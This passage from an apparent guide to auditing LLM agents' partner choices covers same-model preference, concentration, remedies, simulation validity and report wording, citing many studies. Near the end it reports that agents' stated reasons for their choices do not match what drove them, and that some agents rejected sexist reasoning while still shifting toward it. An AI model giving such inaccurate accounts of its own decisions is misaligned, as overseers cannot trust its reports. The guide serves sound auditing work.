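| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9 | 14 | 6 | 12 | 11 | 5 | 13 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 10.0 |
| Model B | 7 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 6 | 7.0 |
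| Difference | 2 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | −1 | 5 | 6 | 3.0 |

The differences between the ten pairs of runs have a standard deviation of 2.54, so the standard error of their average is 2.54 / √10, or 0.80. The 95% confidence interval is 3.0 ± 2.26 × 0.80, or 1.2 to 4.8 points. Treating all 12,000 choices as independent would give a standard error of about 0.5 and an interval of 2.0 to 4.0, which is too narrow. If the 600 choices in each run were independent, A's estimates would have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, but their actual standard deviation is 3.0. Most of the variation is therefore between runs, and longer runs would do little to reduce it.

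The auditor then repeats the comparison in ten new pairs of runs with a reworded prompt. The difference is 1.4 points with a standard error of 0.80, which is not statistically significant. The auditor cannot tell from this whether the wording changes the effect, because the two results differ by 1.6 points with an interval from −0.8 to 4.0, which includes zero. Averaged over both prompts, a same-model label raises the probability of being chosen by 2.2 points more among A's agents than among B's, with an interval from 1.0 to 3.4.

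## Using the results before deployment

In the invented comparison of models A and B, a same-model label raised a candidate's chance of being picked by 10 percentage points among A's agents and 7 among B's. The operator still has to decide whether B's 7 points is too much. An operator who decides only after seeing the result can easily find reasons to accept it. The audit plan should therefore state, before the first run, the harm the operator fears, the effect that would produce it, the largest acceptable marginal effect, and what the operator will do if the agents exceed it.

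| Feared harm | Effects that could produce it | Measure of the harm | Possible action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable agents get little work | Homophily; status based on an outdated rating | Work that equally capable agents receive | Hide the label or update the ratings |
| A few agents get most of the work | Popularity; status; a favourite that all senders share | Share of work that goes to the three busiest agents | Show how busy each candidate is, or cap its workload |
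| The pool splits into closed groups | Homophily, especially with triadic closure | Share of ties between agents on different models | Put agents on every model in each list |

### Turning a harm into a limit

The operator can work backwards from the harm to the limit. Suppose that the agents in the pool of 45 on model A and 15 on model B are all equally capable, and that each one sees the whole pool and delegates one task. The first column below shows an agent's probability of picking a given candidate on its own model, divided by its probability of picking a given candidate on the other model.

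| Advantage of a same-model candidate | Work a B agent receives, compared with an even share | Delegations between models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 38% |
| 1.5 times | 87% | 31% |
| 2 times | 82% | 26% |
| 3 times | 79% | 21% |
| 10 times | 86% | 9% |

B agents lose work because most senders run on A. Once the preference is very strong, B agents regain some of that work by delegating to each other, but by then the pool has almost split in two. An operator who tracked only workloads would think the problem was easing.

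Suppose the operator accepts a loss of up to 10% for B agents, which corresponds to an advantage of about 1.35 times. On a list of six otherwise identical candidates, this advantage raises a candidate's chance from about 15% to 19% when its label changes to the sender's model, so the limit is about 4 percentage points. Another operator might accept more or less. The calculation leaves out popularity and triadic closure, so the auditor should repeat it by simulating the full fitted model.

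The auditor then compares the whole confidence interval with the limit. If the interval runs from 1 to 3 points, the agents pass. If it runs from 5 to 8, the operator takes the action in the plan. If it runs from 2 to 6, the result is inconclusive, and the plan should specify whether the operator will pay for more runs or treat the result as a failure. In the invented comparison, the interval for B was about 5.5 to 8.5 points, so both models would fail.

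A limit on individual choices is not enough when the concern is concentration. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated a freight market in which 50 LLM agents chose among 20 carriers every day for 30 days. Each carrier had a daily capacity and raised its price when too many agents wanted it. The platform showed each agent a random list of 3 to 20 carriers.

With GPT-5.4 mini, lengthening the lists from 3 carriers to 20 raised the three most popular carriers' share of recent first choices from about 26% to 43%. Yet the agents' preference for the first day's favourite seemed to weaken. When it was on the list, they picked it 57% of the time from lists of 3 (24 percentage points above chance) and 14% of the time from lists of 20 (9 points above chance). Concentration rose because the favourite appeared on more lists. An auditor whose plan limited only the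 marginal effect would have preferred the long lists, so the plan also needs a limit on the harm itself.

### When a preference is wanted

Some systems are designed to make agents favor some partners over others. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) describes one in which each agent keeps a record of how reliable its peers are. The agent also uses other agents' reports but gives them less weight than its own experience, so that false reports can't easily outweigh it. In a system like this, a large status effect is a sign that the design works.

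An agent's preference for a partner is a fault when it does not follow the partner's performance. In the experiment by Choi and colleagues, agents often stayed loyal to the worse of two peers. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested LLM assistants that bought services for customers in a simulated market. Every model tested favoured the first proposal it received, and in some conditions GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it every time. A supplier in that market would therefore gain more from answering quickly than from doing better work.

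DecisionBench directly measures how well agents' choices of partner follow the partners' performance. Gao and colleagues recorded how often each model succeeded at seven skills, such as information retrieval and numerical computation. They then counted how often an agent delegated to the peer with the best record on the skill it needed. An agent choosing at random among ten peers would pick the best one about 10% of the time.

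| What the agent knew about its peers | Delegations to the best peer |
|---|---|
| Names only | 14.2% |
| Descriptions compiled from public sources, in the prompt and on request | 7.5% |
| Measured success rates, in the prompt and on request | 20.8% |
| Measured success rates, on request only | 29.5% |

Agents chose best when they had to look up the success rates themselves, though the last row is based on only 122 delegations. The quality of the finished work hardly differed between conditions, partly because the agents rarely delegated, so an operator who checked only the finished work would have missed the difference in their choices. Gao and colleagues estimate that handing each task to the best peer could have raised success by 15 to 31 percentage points, but this is an optimistic upper bound.

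If agents that run on the same model work better together, some homophily may be worth keeping. An audit can separate wanted from unwanted preferences by including measured performance in the statistical model and applying the limit only to preferences that performance doesn't explain. The operator might still forbid same-model pairs for particular jobs, such as checking code, where the author and reviewer could miss the same errors.

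### Forecasting a remedy

If the agents exceed the limit, the auditor can use a fitted model to quickly forecast the effect of a remedy. For example, to forecast the effect of hiding follower counts, the auditor sets the popularity coefficient to zero, simulates new networks and measures the harm again. This requires no LLM calls, so the auditor can compare many remedies.

In the test that varied followers and ratings separately, one of the four candidates had 40 followers and a rating of 4.8, and was picked 45% of the time. With the follower coefficient at zero, its forecast share is 37.5%, the same as that of the other highly rated candidate. But this forecast depends on agents giving ratings the same weight as before. If they give ratings more weight once the follower counts are gone, so that a high rating makes a candidate five times as likely to be picked instead of three, its share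 will be 41.7%, and the remedy will achieve less than half of the forecast reduction.

A forecast can also fail because the model attributes a pattern to the wrong cause. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, tested this remedy on 500 GPT-4o mini agents that played American social media users. In the basic version of the platform, half of each agent's timeline came from accounts it followed and half from heavily reposted content by others. The top 10% of agents gained roughly three quarters or more of all followers.

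Hiding follower and repost counts barely changed the concentration of followers. The most popular agent had about 190 followers on average, compared with 203 before. Agents also became less selective, and their follow rate rose from 73.6% to 81.5%. Showing other accounts' content in chronological order, without regard to reposts, cut the most popular agent's followers to 56. The feed seems to have driven the concentration far more than the visible counts did. A network model with a popularity term but no measure of exposure could have attributed the feed's effect to the counts and predicted a large benefit from hiding them.

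Hiding agents' biographies did little to reduce political homophily, perhaps because their posts still revealed their politics. Hiding base-model labels could fail in a similar way if agents can recognise a model from its writing. The remedy that reduced concentration also strengthened the link between extreme views and influence.

In the freight market, a forecast can be far off because the agents' choices change the conditions they face. Ezaki and colleagues held the first day's choices fixed and replayed them with new random lists. With all 20 carriers on the list, the top three received 80% of daily choices in the replay. In the live simulation, their share settled at about 43% because the favourites filled up and became expensive. Ezaki and colleagues ran the replay to find out why longer lists raised concentration, but a forecast from a fitted model with fixed preferences and no prices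 would make the same error.

They also tested remedies with live agents:

- Showing each carrier's remaining capacity cut the top three's share from 46% to 29% and roughly doubled the average benefit to shippers.
- Mixing agents from three vendors had no clear effect. On the first day, all three vendors' models tended to pick the same favourite.
- Adding a popularity score to the list had no clear effect either. The estimated change was −2 percentage points, with an interval from −9 to 5.

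The last result does not show that popularity scores are harmless. Ezaki and colleagues warn that failing to detect a difference is not evidence of equality, and they had only five runs with the score. If the operator had set a limit of 3 points on any rise in concentration, this interval would not show whether the rise was within the limit.

The auditor can use a forecast to choose which remedies to try. The auditor should then run the real agents again with and without the remedy, using the same tasks and starting conditions in each pair of runs. The comparison should cover both the harm named in the audit plan and side effects, such as worse task results or a new favourite among the agents.

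### From simulation to deployment

Even a fresh run is a simulation. Much of the research on how realistic such simulations are is about whether LLMs behave like people. That question is largely irrelevant to an audit of partner choice, because the agents in the simulation are the ones the operator plans to release. But everything around them may differ after release, including the tasks, the size of the pool, how long agents remember and which other companies' agents they meet.

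Studies that use LLMs in place of people are still useful for deciding what to check. *From Rule-Based to LLM-Based Agents* simulates friendship networks in high school classrooms. The researchers first built agents with simple rules, which they adjusted until the simulated networks resembled real ones in density, communities, reciprocity and other features. They then replaced the rules with an LLM, which they did not adjust. The LLM agents produced about the right number of ties and level of overall connectivity, but they did not consistently reproduce the communities or the patterns of relationships.

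The comparison gives the rules an advantage, since only they were fitted to the data. But it still shows that a simulation can get the number of ties right and the groups wrong. An operator worried about closed groups should check that the simulated groups resemble those in a real system, because matching the overall number of delegations would be weak evidence that the groups are realistic.

In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) showed real posts to 13,835 GPT-4o mini agents and added verified news to some of their feeds. The agents who saw the added news engaged with news more, as people had in an earlier field experiment, and the gain relative to the amount of added news was similar. The field experiment measured news watching, while the simulation measured likes, shares and comments. Still, the result suggests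 that a simulation can at least predict the direction of a remedy's effect.

Few simulations undergo even this much checking. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies that used interacting LLM agents to model human behaviour. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective judgments, such as whether the agents seemed believable, and 22 used such judgments as their main method of validation. In some cases an LLM made the judgment. One person classified all the studies, so the counts are a little uncertain.

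Larooij and Törnberg propose that, at a minimum, the check should test the mechanism that the simulation is meant to explain, it should use outside evidence, and the results should hold over several runs. For a study of how algorithms affect interactions, they give tie formation as an example of a suitable target and writing style as an unsuitable one. They also warn that an LLM may reproduce a well-known social pattern because its training data described it. Finding homophily or a few dominant hubs in a simulation is therefore poor evidence that the simulation is realistic.

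A small pilot is the natural outside evidence for an audit. The operator could let the agents handle a fraction of the real work, log every candidate set, and test whether the model fitted to the simulation predicts the agents' choices in the pilot. The same-model marginal effect should also be similar in the pilot and the simulation for comparable candidate sets. If it is 9 points in the pilot but 3 in the simulation, something in the real setting changes how agents choose, and the operator should not rely on the simulation.

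### Larger groups

A pilot usually has fewer agents than the full system, and that difference can matter a great deal. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which randomly paired agents each named one of two words and scored points if their words matched. Each agent remembered its last five meetings. The researchers measured how likely each of four LLMs was to say each word after every possible history, then used those probabilities to simulate groups of up to many thousands of agents.

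Individual GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between the words "White" and "African", but groups of 3 settled on "African" 60% of the time. This rose to 72% in groups of 10, 98% in groups of 100 and practically 100% in groups of 1,000. In another case, individual Llama 3.1 agents preferred one word, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

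A test of single agents would have missed the first bias and got the direction of the second wrong. The study gives only indirect evidence about partner choice, because the program paired the agents at random and rewarded them for agreeing. No one seems to know whether partner preferences have similar thresholds. An auditor can look for them by repeating the simulation with, say, 30, 60, 120 and 240 agents, with the same mix of models and list length each time. If the harm grows with the number of agents, a result from 60 agents should not justify a release with 6,000.

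### Why field data do not settle the matter

An auditor who skips the simulation and studies agents already in use on a public platform often can't tell which choices the agents made themselves. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tries to separate agents acting on their own from agents whose owners told them what to post. Moltbook's agents normally wake on a schedule, every four hours or more, so regular gaps between posts suggest an agent acting alone and irregular gaps suggest a human.

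Of the 7,807 authors with at least three posts, 26.5% posted regularly and 36.8% irregularly, with the rest in between. Li traced six phenomena that had made Moltbook famous, including agents' claims to be conscious and their invention of a religion. None began with a clearly autonomous agent. Three began with irregular posters, one with a mixed case, and two with authors who had posted too little to classify.

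Posting patterns after a platform shutdown support the method. When Moltbook reopened after about 44 hours, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, and 87.7% of the authors who posted in the first six hours were irregular posters, compared with 36.9% overall. But timing is an indirect sign. An agent's schedule may be irregular for technical reasons, and an account with three posts has only two gaps between posts to compare. There is good evidence that people drove much of the viral content, but weaker evidence that they drove any particular account.

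Some recorded ties may therefore reflect an owner's preferences rather than the agent's. An auditor could refit the model without the most active accounts, four of which wrote 32% of the comments in Li's data, and again without the accounts that post irregularly. A company's own pilot avoids much of this problem because the company knows when a person intervened.

### Cheaper tests and injected bias

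A full audit with many runs is expensive, but a paired-choice test can show whether one is worth doing. Wang and colleagues needed only about 500 LLM calls for their test of personality, and their script works with other models.

*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) showed each LLM ten predictions from a human expert and ten from an algorithm, along with the correct answers, and asked it to bet $100 on one of the two. One of them, chosen at random, was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. This design would work well for base models if an auditor replaced "human" and "algorithm" with the names of two models. If agents bet on their own model even when it has the worse record, the name influences them more than the evidence does.

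A test like this can find a strong preference in an afternoon. But it can't show that a system has no such preference, because agents may behave differently once they have a history together, as GPT-6 Astra did in Chen's experiments.

Injecting a fault instead measures how much damage a partner can do once others have chosen it. In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) built networks of five agents that made yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a person would earn more than $50,000. They replaced some agents' answers with openly sexist ones, then compared the other decisions with those in a run without the replacement.

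The two main measures are divergence and adoption. Divergence is the share of all decisions that change, and adoption is the share that move towards the injected bias minus the share that move away. If 20 of 100 decisions change, 14 towards the bias and 6 away from it, divergence is 20% and adoption is 8%. A system with high divergence and adoption near zero is unstable but does not follow the bias.

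The position of the faulty agent mattered most in a star-shaped network, where one central agent exchanged answers with four others. With Qwen3-8B, a biased answer from the centre changed about 27% of the outer agents' decisions. Biased answers from one to three outer agents changed almost none of the centre's final decisions, but those from all four changed about 13.5%. Standard fairness scores did not reflect some of the instability. In a chain of Gemma-4-12B agents, injecting biased answers reversed up to 20% of final decisions while the main fairness score hardly changed.

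Chataigner and colleagues fixed the networks in advance, so their experiment does not test how agents choose partners. The auditor could combine it with a test that does by taking the networks that the agents formed, finding the most popular agents and injecting faults into them. If the errors spread widely, the operator has a stronger reason to limit concentration, even if the popular agents are currently the best ones. The effects may differ in larger networks, with newer models or with subtler bias.

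### Benchmarks and rules

Some researchers have begun to report partner choice as a routine measure. DecisionBench, for example, reports a model's preference for its own vendor alongside quality, cost and speed. Its figures come from one run per condition, so they are better suited to spotting a possible problem than to approving a system.

Chataigner and colleagues note that regulation such as the EU AI Act increasingly requires audits of AI systems, but that existing audit frameworks mostly examine systems one at a time. This leaves open whether the Act, any technical standard or any developer's release policy calls for a test of partner choice. Operators should check the rules for their own systems and should not assume that a general bias audit covers how their agents choose partners.

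### What the audit report should contain

Another team should be able to repeat the audit from the report. It needs:

- the plan, with its date, covering the harm, the effect, the limits and the action;
- every setting in the earlier checklist, from the definition of a tie to the versions of the base models;
- the number of runs, including any that failed or that the auditor left out, with the reasons;
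- the marginal effects and measures of harm, with intervals based on the variation between runs;
- the results of the recovery tests and the checks of fit;
- every remedy tried, with both its forecast and its result in fresh runs;
- the known differences between the simulation and the planned system, and the changes that would require a new audit, such as a new model version or a much larger pool.

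The wording of the conclusions matters too. The figures below are invented.

| The report may state | The report may not state |
|---|---|
| A same-model label raised a candidate's chance of being picked by 2 points (interval 1 to 3), which is below the limit of 4. | The agents are unbiased. |
| The interval runs from −1 to 6 points, so the audit did not settle whether the effect exceeds the limit. | The effect was not significant, so the agents have no preference. |
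| Agents chose partners on their own model more often than chance on a public platform, and several explanations fit the data. | Agents on the platform prefer their own model. |
| In ten new pairs of runs, hiding the label halved the effect. | Hiding the label will halve the effect after release. |
| Agents gave ability as their reason in 80% of choices. | Agents chose partners for their ability. |

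The evidence against relying on stated reasons, as in the last row, goes beyond Lee's simulations. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found that agents' statements about who was responsible for a joint decision had little to do with how far they had compromised. The agents moved towards their partners' positions about as much as people did, but showed little of the mutual adjustment seen between people, so a similar overall result came from a different process. In the injection experiment, some agents explicitly rejected sexist reasoning but still shifted their decisions towards the bias.
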